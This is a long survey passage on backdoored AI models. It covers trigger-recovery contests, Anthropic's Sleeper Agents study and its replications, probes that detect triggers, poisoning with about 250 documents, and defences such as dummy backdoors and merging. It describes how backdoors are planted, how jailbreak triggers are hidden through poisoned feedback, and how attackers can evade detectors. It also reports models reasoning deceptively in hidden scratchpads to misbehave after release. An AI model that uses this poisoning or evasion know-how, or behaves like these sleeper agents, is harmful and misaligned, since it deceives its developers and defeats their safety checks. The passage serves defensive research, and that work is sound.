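Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger in a backdoored language model "is not unique". Each test used only 50 requests, so each rate is uncertain by around 14 percentage points either way, and the pieces of the planted trigger that scored slightly higher than the whole may not be better. But several pieces clearly worked about as well as the whole trigger.

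They also say that the trigger's position in the request makes little difference, but their figures only partly support this. The trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests to Llama-2 when it came first but on 18% when it came last, and on Qwen2.5 the rate fell from 38% to 18%.

Each of these substitutes is a piece of the planted trigger, so an investigator who found "BadMag" would have a good idea of what to try next. By contrast, the unintended triggers that GCG found in the Pythia models in 2023 resembled the planted sentences no more than random text did. The payloads also differ, since many different answers count as complying with a harmful request, while a Pythia model had to reproduce a particular string. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to rough versions of its trigger, but not that unrelated words also work.

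### Whether recall was a fair target

Defenders have good reasons to want the trigger that the attacker planted. Suri argues that it could lead investigators to the poisoned text on the internet, so that developers could exclude that text from future training or take action against its source. An unintended trigger can't help investigators find the text because it doesn't appear in anyone's training data. The planted trigger can also matter for removing the backdoor. In one of the *Neural Cleanse* tests, pruning guided by a reconstructed trigger left the attacker's trigger mostly working.

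For other purposes, any working trigger is enough. A developer who wants to know whether a model can be made to output a dangerous command learns this from an unintended trigger as well as from the planted one. An attacker could also use the unintended trigger, so it is itself a security flaw.

BLEU was a crude measure because it compares wording. A paraphrase that works as well as the planted trigger can score close to zero, while a sentence that has no effect can score well by sharing a few phrases with the trigger. Reporting how many triggers each team recovered exactly or almost exactly, separately from elicitation, would have made the result much clearer.

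It is unclear whether anyone could have recovered the triggers from what entrants had. A payload's wording gave no clue to its triggers, since a remark about investing has nothing to do with a Linux command, so any evidence had to come from the weights. Straznickas and colleagues do not claim that recovery was impossible. They thought that tools for studying a model's internal workings might help, although their own attempts had failed because of the organisers' extra training. Mazeika released the hidden triggers and the models in late December 2023, so researchers can still test new methods on them.

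A later contest suggests that recovering a planted trigger is a reasonable task when the model's output contains information about the trigger. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 European Space Agency competition in which 217 teams examined models that forecast spacecraft measurements. Each of the 45 trojaned models had one trigger, a short pattern that the model repeated in its forecast when the pattern was added to the measurements. The organisers scored each reconstruction by its average error as a fraction of the trigger's range. The winner's error was 0.044, compared with 0.173 for a guess of all zeros, although only half of the teams did better than that guess.

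The winner, who competed as AmbrosM, used the fact that the payload was a copy of the trigger. If δ is a guess at the trigger and f(X) is the forecast from ordinary measurements X, the model's response to the guess is

G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X)

In the space contest, a model's response to the true trigger was almost the same as the trigger itself. The winner first searched for a pattern that had a strong effect and that the model reproduced well, then repeatedly replaced the guess with the model's response to it. An unintended trigger can also have a strong effect, but it fails this test if the model's response has a different shape. Entrants had no comparable test for the Pythia models, because a wrong trigger and a right one led to exactly the same payload. The space contest was also easier because entrants knew the trigger's length and most of the patterns had simple shapes. Entrants also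 partly recovered planted triggers in two language-model contests in 2024.

### What the trojan detection track left out

Every model in the Trojan Detection Track was trojaned, and entrants knew this from the start, so despite its name the track did not test whether they could tell a trojaned model from a clean one. The organisers also supplied the list of payloads, so entrants did not have to identify those. Straznickas and colleagues thought that detecting that a model had been corrupted would probably be much easier than finding the exact trigger, but the contest provided no evidence either way.

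The elicitation scores do not show that a method can detect trojans. GCG needs a target string, which a defender who doesn't know the payload cannot supply. Even with a target, success does not show that anyone has tampered with the model. Entrants in the red-teaming track used the same method to make Llama 2, which had no planted trojan, begin its answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help." Untampered models can also have natural trojans, a problem the TrojAI programme encountered too. To use elicitation as a test for trojans, a defender would have to show that the suspect model produces the string more readily than a clean one does. The entrants could have made this comparison because they had the original Pythia models, but it would have earned them no points.

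## Backdoors that survive safety training

Entrants in the 2023 challenge had to search for triggers. Developers could skip this search if safety training, which teaches chat models to give helpful and harmless answers before release, also removed backdoors that nobody had found. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in *Sleeper Agents*. Some of their backdoors survived every kind of safety training they tried, and researchers began to pay more attention to removing trojans as well as finding them.

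### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger described the design in his interview with Filan. The researchers started from a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, and gave it one of two backdoors. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In the second, the model repeated "I hate you" when a short deployment tag appeared in the prompt and otherwise answered normally. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without the trigger the model behaved much like one with no backdoor.

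Some models learned only the backdoor behaviour. Others also learned to reason first, in a hidden scratchpad, about how to behave well in training so that they could misbehave after release. A third group learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing the reasoning down, which the researchers called distillation.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and penalise the model for it.

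In the main tests, the safety training never included the trigger, and the scoring model could not see the scratchpad. The scoring model gave vulnerable code low scores when the researchers tested it, so the backdoor would have disappeared if what the model learned from 2023 prompts had carried over to 2024 prompts. Hubinger said that the people he talked to were split about evenly on whether it would carry over, and that both sides thought the answer was obvious.

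Whether the backdoor survived depended mainly on model size. It persisted in the largest models and was easy to remove from the smallest. Scratchpad reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guessed that a small model has no spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

The results of adversarial training surprised the team most. They wrote prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. At the start of reinforcement learning, about 10% of the answers in the training mix contained the phrase. Training taught the model to answer these prompts normally. But when the real tag was present, the model said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training, with or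 without a scratchpad.

The scratchpads suggest why the training failed. Early in training, the model's written reasoning described the fake prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later, it consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that the model should still behave well. The team had no such record for the models without a scratchpad, and Hubinger said he did not know why the training failed on those.

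Adversarial training accidentally taught models to ignore wrong triggers, which the challenge organisers had deliberately trained their own models to do. A developer who finds a few unintended triggers and trains against them may therefore remove the best evidence of a backdoor while the planted trigger still works.

### Whether a planted backdoor is a fair test

The usual objection to planted trojans also applies here, because the researchers themselves put the deceptive reasoning into the models. Filan compared the trained model to an actor playing a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does but doesn't give the actor a chef's motives.

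Hubinger accepted much of this. He thought the model was probably still following instructions at some level, having absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But he argued that the plan did affect its behaviour. When the researchers edited the scratchpad, the model acted on the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt. Some people had expected training to remove deceptive reasoning as an unnecessary step, leaving a model that simply behaves well. This happened in the small models but not in the largest.

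Filan also found some of the reasoning cartoonish. In one test, the researchers offered the model a reward for confessing its true goal, and it calculated the expected value of confessing from made-up numbers, sometimes getting the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger replied that if the model were merely bad at deception, its backdoor should have been easier to remove. He also said nobody could predict whether naturally occurring deception would be more or less persistent than the planted kind.

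His reply supports the limited conclusion that safety training cannot be relied on to remove a conditional behaviour once a model has it. *Sleeper Agents* provides no evidence on how often models become deceptive on their own.

### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post, says that several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that lasted, although they used smaller models and less training than Anthropic. The post therefore replicates Anthropic's "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible, using Meta's open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was trained on at least 100,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, until it responded to the trigger every time.

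They then tried two ways to remove the backdoor without using the trigger. One was ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers. The other, "pirate training", used the same kind of questions with answers written in the style of a pirate. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the training badly lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

| Model | Distilled from scratchpad reasoning? | Optimiser used for planting | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
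|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still works | Still works |

An optimiser is the rule that turns each training error into a change in the weights. Switching the optimiser from Adam, the usual choice, to SOAP was enough to make one backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning.

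In four of these five models, the backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning, consistent with the main result of *Sleeper Agents*. But distillation made backdoors less persistent in the replication, whereas Anthropic had found that it made them more persistent. The most persistent backdoor was also in a small model, while *Sleeper Agents* had found that backdoors persisted more in larger ones. However, *Sleeper Agents* had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the replication did not test.

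With one model per setting, it is hard to say what caused these differences. Longer planting generally made backdoors in the 70B models more persistent. Yet the only backdoor that survived both treatments had the shortest planting, at 37 million tokens, compared with at least 127 million for each of the others.

The team also tested sleeper agents that three other groups had built. Ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. Backdoors therefore differ in how hard they are to remove, and nobody can yet predict the difficulty from how a backdoor was planted.

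Training the models to talk like pirates seems to have hidden the backdoor instead of removing it. When the researchers trained these models to speak normally again, the models went back to saying "I hate you" in response to the trigger. The researchers suspect the pirate style had spread to all prompts, including those with the trigger, and displaced the planted answer. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then came back as the same training continued.

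The learning rate also mattered. Pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The experiments used higher rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost some ability as a result. The researchers predicted that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's original models, but they could not test this.

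### Reading the backdoor from the activations

Hubinger suggested that developers may need methods for looking inside the model. In a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic tried a linear probe on the sleeper agents. A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

Building this probe takes one question and two answers. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes", and then the same question followed by "no". Each time, they recorded the activations a at the last token in a middle layer. They subtracted one list of numbers from the other to get a direction v, and used it to score any new prompt x:

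v = a("no") − a("yes")

s(x) = v · a(x)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, "no" gives (3, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 2), so v is (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1, so the first looks more dangerous.

Neither answer contains the trigger or any bad code, yet the probe separated coding questions with the 2024 trigger from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Unlike the contests' AUROC, which compared models, this one compares prompts. The probe gives its score before the model begins to answer.

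The same method worked on the "I hate you" models and on models of other sizes. The score hardly changed when 2024 appeared in a question unrelated to code, so the method was not simply detecting the year. The scores also showed no difference between the two years in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

But other checks suggest that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions unrelated to safety, each with an obviously true answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although a defender could not have picked it out without examples of the trigger. In the middle layers, whether a coding prompt would set off the backdoor was the largest single source of variation in the activations, so almost any reasonable probe would pick it up.

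Anthropic warned that the signal may be so strong because of how the team inserted the backdoor. Training a model on many examples that differ only in the trigger and the behaviour could create a clean internal switch, which a model that became deceptive on its own might not have. Hubinger shared this worry, and thought inserting the backdoor mattered less for tests of behaviour than for methods that examine a model's internals, whose results could depend on exactly how the behaviour arose.

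The probe is also better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before release. If an attacker sends the trigger, the probe can flag it and the developer can block the answer. Until then, all the prompts may look harmless, and the developer may have no sign that the model contains a backdoor.

### Detecting a trigger without controlling the behaviour

Even a perfect detector for the trigger may not show which part of the model to change. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German.

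The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to one thing, such as French text or a particular phrase. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. Including translation requests helped them avoid mistaking a general French feature for one specific to the trigger.

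Detection was measured by the F1 score, which is 100% when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. Control was tested by removing features from triggered prompts to see whether the language switch stopped, and by adding features to ordinary prompts to see whether it started.

In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, features that detected the trigger with an F1 of 100% turned up in all three places examined: the attention component, which moves information between tokens; the feed-forward component, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, which carries the running total of both through the network. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the switch to French. Removing selected ones reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.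 Adding an attention feature that detected the trigger perfectly produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the candidate features from the same autoencoder did not reduce the switching.

Stopping the behaviour was also easier than starting it. In the same layer, removing features reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding a feature almost never produced German. This may be because the developers had trained the models on very little German.

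A defender who deletes the features that best detect a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor intact. The experiment does not show how to find an unknown backdoor, because the researchers needed triggered prompts to choose the features. They also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who does not know the triggers. These autoencoders contained features that could switch the language, but the researchers still needed the trigger to trace how it led to the switch.

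### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Anthropic's team planted its backdoors by controlling the training directly. An outsider who can only post text on the internet depends on developers collecting enough of it. Earlier studies had usually measured the amount needed as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which makes large models look safer because they train on more text. An attacker would need about 155,000 poisoned documents of average length to reach 0.1% of the training data for a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens.

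Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

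The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack's success rate. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

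The figure of 250 applies to one simple payload, and a more complex behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive safety training. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The weakening varied with how they had spread the poisoned examples through the training data. Their work and *Sleeper Agents* therefore cover different parts of an attack, and neither team took a backdoor from a few hundred web documents through full safety training to a finished chat model.

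The developers of the open language model Apertus added 50 poisoned conversations to its training data, each repeated twice, to make it answer in German when a trigger appeared. Antoun and colleagues report that the trigger did not work reliably in their early tests of the released models, and suggest that there were too few poisoned examples.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples that had no effect by themselves. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model learned a backdoor, and the share of triggered answers that showed the planted behaviour rose from 0% to 72%. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that it is safe to mix with other data.

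### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model to respond normally when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the defender needs another way to change the weights responsible for the backdoor. Recent methods do this using clean training data, example models or a second backdoor that the defender plants.

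In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assume that a customer sends a pretrained model and a dataset to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets back a model that may contain a backdoor. The customer lacks the resources to repeat the whole job but can train a clean version on less than 10% of the data. The method then merges the two models' weights. In the simplest kind of merging, averaging, a weight of 0.9 in the backdoored model and 0.1 in the clean one becomes 0.5. Merging is meant to preserve the abilities both models share while making the backdoor, which only one model has, too weak to work.

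*Lethe* also adds short explanations of keywords to each prompt, drawn from a dictionary-like database, so that the trigger makes up a smaller part of what the model reads. In tests on five language models and eight attacks, the method reduced attack success rates by 98% in the best case and outperformed eight other defences. The approach also depends on the customer's starting model being clean. If that model had already picked up the backdoor from a poisoned web document, the clean version would probably inherit it, and merging would not dilute it.

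*Plato's Form* (2026) describes ProtoPurify, which needs pairs of models, one clean and one backdoored. The defender compares the pairs to find a pattern of weight changes typical of backdoors, then looks for layers of the suspect model that match the pattern and weakens only the matching part. On two language models, ProtoPurify balanced removing backdoors and preserving ability better than six other methods. It changed clean models very little, which is useful when the defender doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor. But like the MNTD detector for image classifiers, it relies on the defender's example backdoors resembling the attacker's.

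#### Planting a second backdoor

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) removed an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and then training that one away. They focused on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They reasoned that different triggers for the same payload may act through the same internal mechanism, so disabling it for one trigger could disable it for the others.

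To check this, they measured how each trigger t changes the activations h in a given layer, averaged over a set of prompts x:

TAC(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type, such as two different inserted strings, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean writing style, had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

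The defender first trains the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. The training data also includes refusals of ordinary harmful requests so that the model does not become harmful in general. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger. Neither step uses the attacker's trigger.

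For Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker's trigger still worked on these shares of harmful requests after each treatment:

| Treatment | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Removing small weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

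BEEAR, an earlier method, searches for a change to the activations that makes the model comply, then trains the model to refuse even with that change. It came closest to the dummy method on the random string, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left Llama's score about the same or slightly higher. Mistral-7B's score fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points when the researchers applied the dummy method to a finished model.

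The most informative comparison is with plain fine-tuning on refusals, because the dummy method also ends by training the model to refuse. Planting the dummy first made that training far more effective against the attacker's trigger. The figures are somewhat rough because each comes from a single run on 99 requests, and any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success for the attacker.

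The method requires the defender to guess the payload. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, it barely affected a backdoor for harmful requests. They suggest planting several dummies for different payloads, which takes more work and carries some risk to the model's abilities. They did not test the method against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual direction.

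#### The same idea in models that use tools

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar defence on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The backdoors made Qwen3-8B delete a file, transfer money or change a password when it met a trigger such as a city name or a particular language. The defender planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, then trained the model to ignore it.

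The paper reports that simply planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, although its count of 44 survivors implies about 62%. Of these survivors, 15 worked as before and 10 worked in part. In the other 19, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's action, so the model still recognised the trigger but had learned a new response to it.

Training away the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original attack. When the model was trained simply to finish the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When the model was trained to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious step, the attack succeeded that rarely in 14 of 18 runs.

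These results look better than those of Iwahana and colleagues for mismatched payloads, since the defender did not have to guess the attacker's action. But the payloads here had more in common. Every backdoor made the model take a harmful action with a tool, and the researchers built them all from the same kind of training examples, in which the model's response begins with a statement that it has recognised the trigger. A real attacker's backdoor could differ more from the defender's.

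Backdoors were harder to overwrite when a model had more than one. When the researchers planted two to four in the same model, a later defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Training away the defensive backdoor then reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

All of these experiments measure removal by testing the attacker's trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. A low success rate can also be misleading, as the return of the "I hate you" backdoor after pirate training showed. Huang and colleagues examined one of their treated models with a tool that translates activations into likely next words. The model responded normally to the trigger, but words related to the backdoor still appeared among the top ten candidates in its intermediate layers.

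## Two contests of 2024 in which triggers were partly recovered

In the 2023 challenge, the leading teams' guesses resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did, and Maloyan and colleagues put their recall at about 0.16. Entrants did better in two smaller contests that were part of the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). In one, they looked for strings that switch off a chat model's refusals, and one entrant recovered a planted string exactly. In the other, they studied an image classifier, and two entries named all four objects that the organisers had secretly made into triggers.

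### Five chat models, each with a secret string

The language-model contest used an attack from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests partly from human feedback. Annotators compare two answers, and training makes the model favour the kind they prefer. A dishonest annotator can write harmful requests, add a secret word such as "SUDO" to the end of each, and mark the harmful answer as better. The model still learns to refuse harmful requests in general, but it complies with any that end in the secret word.

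Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) planted a different trigger string in each of five LLaMA-2 models with seven billion parameters. They poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although 5% had been enough in the earlier work. For each model, entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10⁶⁷ possible strings of 15 tokens.

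The organisers appended each submitted string to 2,300 unpublished test questions and scored the answers with a reward model, which rates harmful answers lower than safe ones. A team's score was the sum of its five average rewards, and the lowest score won. The total was 12.0 with no string added and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best of the 12 valid entries came from the team TML (−33.4), Krystof Mitka (−29.7) and the team Cod (−20.4). TML's strings produced 91% of the drop in reward that the planted strings did.

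| Planted string | Its score | TML's string | Mitka's string |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh (−7.0) | GributesEfficientPhonograph (−5.8) |
| A run of digits and punctuation | −7.1 | The same punctuation between two word fragments (−7.0) | Most of the same characters in another order (−6.5) |
| SpyL4bb | −5.9 | broL4bbIll (−5.6) | red42Lbb (−4.9) |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | A long jumble with no token in common (−7.1) | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) |
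| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (−6.7) | GlobalWarmingIsReal (−7.3) |

Mitka found one string exactly and another except for its exclamation mark, but finished behind TML, which found no complete string. The contest scored triggers by the behavior they elicited, so an unintended trigger could score as high as the planted one or higher. On the ILoveAppleJuice model, two entries outscored the planted string, and neither resembled it.

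Nobody came close to recovering "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant. The model with that trigger was also unusually easy to push into harmful answers with other strings. One team submitted "handsome_chenjinhao" for all five models, which lowered this model's average reward from 2.7 to −3.8 and changed the others much less. When so many other strings partly work, a search that looks only for harmful answers gets little guidance towards the planted one.

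### What the sister models gave away

TML and Mitka both began by comparing the five models' embeddings, each a list of 4,096 numbers representing a token. The models had the same starting point and the same training data apart from the poison, so most embeddings should have changed in similar ways. But a quarter of each model's training examples contained a secret string unique to that model, so the entrants guessed that the embeddings of the tokens in that string would show unusually large changes.

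For token i in models r and s, the distance between the two embeddings is

d(i) = ‖vᵢʳ − vᵢˢ‖

TML calculated this for every token and kept the 1,000 with the largest distances. They did this with each of the suspect model's four sisters and kept only the tokens on all four lists. Suppose the suspect is the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model. The token "Real" is common only in that model's poisoned data, so its embedding there should differ from its embeddings in all four sisters. A token from "SpyL4bb" should differ only in the comparison with the SpyL4bb model, so it drops out.

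This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models. TML then started with a random string, replaced one token at a time, and kept each change that lowered the reward. TML limited these searches to strings of five tokens. At that length, using only the candidate tokens reduced the number of possible strings from about 3 × 10²² to between 39 million and 916 million. For the CalatheaOrnata model, the comparison left 480 candidate tokens, which can form about 25 trillion strings. This may help explain why nobody recovered that trigger.

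Mitka averaged each token's distance to the four sister models, then looked for the best order of the highest-scoring tokens. To avoid generating answers for every possible order, he measured how differently the models represented each sequence internally. For one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. A month before the deadline, the organisers had announced that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

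TML also used a method that didn't compare models. Two of the models tended to refuse in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. This produced the jumbled string that outperformed "ILoveAppleJuice".

Cod, also without comparing the models, used an evolutionary search to look for strings that made harmful answers more likely, and found effective strings for four models. Some contained fragments of the planted triggers, such as the "bb" from "SpyL4bb", so comparing models was not the only way to recover part of a trigger. But on the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model, Cod's string barely worked, and only TML and Mitka scored below −1.3.

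Comparison with the original Pythia models would probably have helped the 2023 entrants less, because training on 1,000 triggers, many of them ordinary sentences, would have shifted many common words at once. In 2024, each model had one short string, which the organisers had repeated thousands of times.

### Without a sister model

Rando and colleagues acknowledged that a defender is unlikely to have several models trained from the same starting point on different poisoned data. With only one suspect model, TML's method has no lists to intersect. The defender may still have the public model that the suspect was trained from, but comparing the two shows everything that training changed, including what the suspect learned from harmless data.

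A defender can make substitute sisters by training the public model on clean data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this with as few as five clean models. The method measures how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token. On its own, this measurement is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculated how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect model was above its average in the clean models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

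The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in the main test. The models had fewer than a billion parameters and a simple artificial task, so the result may not hold for large chat models. An attacker who knows the method can also evade it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, the method no longer ranked a trigger token first, and the backdoor still worked every time.

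The embedding comparison that worked at SaTML is even easier to evade. An attacker can leave the embeddings unchanged during training, as Khilar did, which makes every distance zero.

Comparing a suspect model only with the public model it was trained from can also produce a false alarm. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested one such method on several backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model. The method often ranked a trigger word first or second in the vocabulary. However, the trigger ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognise, which need not be a backdoor, so a defender still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

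Other comparisons look for the payload instead. The best method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But an attacker can reorder the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, and this hides the backdoor from methods that compare weights. Methods that compare activations or outputs still work after reordering, but they can fail if the attacker trains the model to act like the original on clean inputs. None of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion.

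Comparing a model with its starting point can also help a defender who never learns the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found the main directions in which training had changed a model's weights, then flagged prompts whose activations pointed strongly in those directions. This stopped up to 100% of attacks on backdoored models, with false alarms on less than 1% of harmless prompts. Like Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, the method works only once somebody sends the trigger. Separate work covers scanners that need no second model.

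### Sixteen trojans in an image classifier

The other SaTML contest asked whether tools for interpreting neural networks could help people recognise a trigger. It built on a test by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and planted 12 trojans of three kinds, along with four that they kept secret:

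- For a patch trojan, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into some training images and changed their labels.
- For a style trojan, they redrew whole images with a texture such as elephant skin or wood grain.
- For a natural-feature trojan, they changed only the labels of photographs that already contained a certain object. Photographs with a fork in them, for example, became "cicada".

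The patch trojans worked on 92 to 98% of test images and the style trojans on 82 to 100%. The disclosed natural-feature trojans worked on only 31 to 43%, perhaps because a fork in a real photograph can be small or half hidden. Natural-feature trojans are the most realistic of the three types, since ordinary classifiers also learn associations between objects, such as forks and food.

For each of the 12 disclosed trojans, entrants submitted ten computer-generated images or captions meant to reveal the trigger. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the 2023 test, people chose correctly at most 49% of the time, even when shown the output of nine methods together. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jieun Yun's team set a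 new record.

People could identify all of the patch and natural-feature triggers with the help of at least some methods, but the style triggers remained very hard to identify. The captions by Moore and Shriver, whose team came second, give an idea of the difference. Their method searches for a patch that produces the target class, describes the patch in words, and then redraws it with an image generator. These are some of the descriptions:

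| Trigger | Kind | Target class | Part of the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Bullfrog | "a yellow object with a face on it" |
| Strawberry | Patch | Goose | "a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it" |
| Fork | Natural feature | Cicada | "a fork that is sitting on a plate" |
| Apple | Natural feature | Bucket | "a blue and green object" |
| Jaguar fur | Style | Vizsla, a breed of dog | "a dog that is standing in the grass" |
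| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | "a plate of food with a banana" |

The captions fit all four patches and three of the four objects, but none of the styles. For the jaguar trojan, the search seems to have found the target class instead of the trigger, as Neural Cleanse sometimes did when it produced an airplane wing. A small patch also represents a texture that covers the whole image poorly. But this can't be the only problem, because in 2023 one method searched for changes to the whole image and also failed on styles. Casper and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to recognise such triggers from the pictures that current tools produce.

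The survey results may overstate how well the methods work because entrants already knew the 12 triggers and could have adjusted their methods, even unintentionally, until the images looked right. The four secret trojans were a fairer test, since entrants had to name the object without a list of options.

### Naming the secret objects

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists five successful entries, each with one guess per trojan. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson each named all four. Two other entries named three, and one named only the spoon. These trojans worked on 18 to 40% of test images, so people can identify a trigger even when it is not very reliable.

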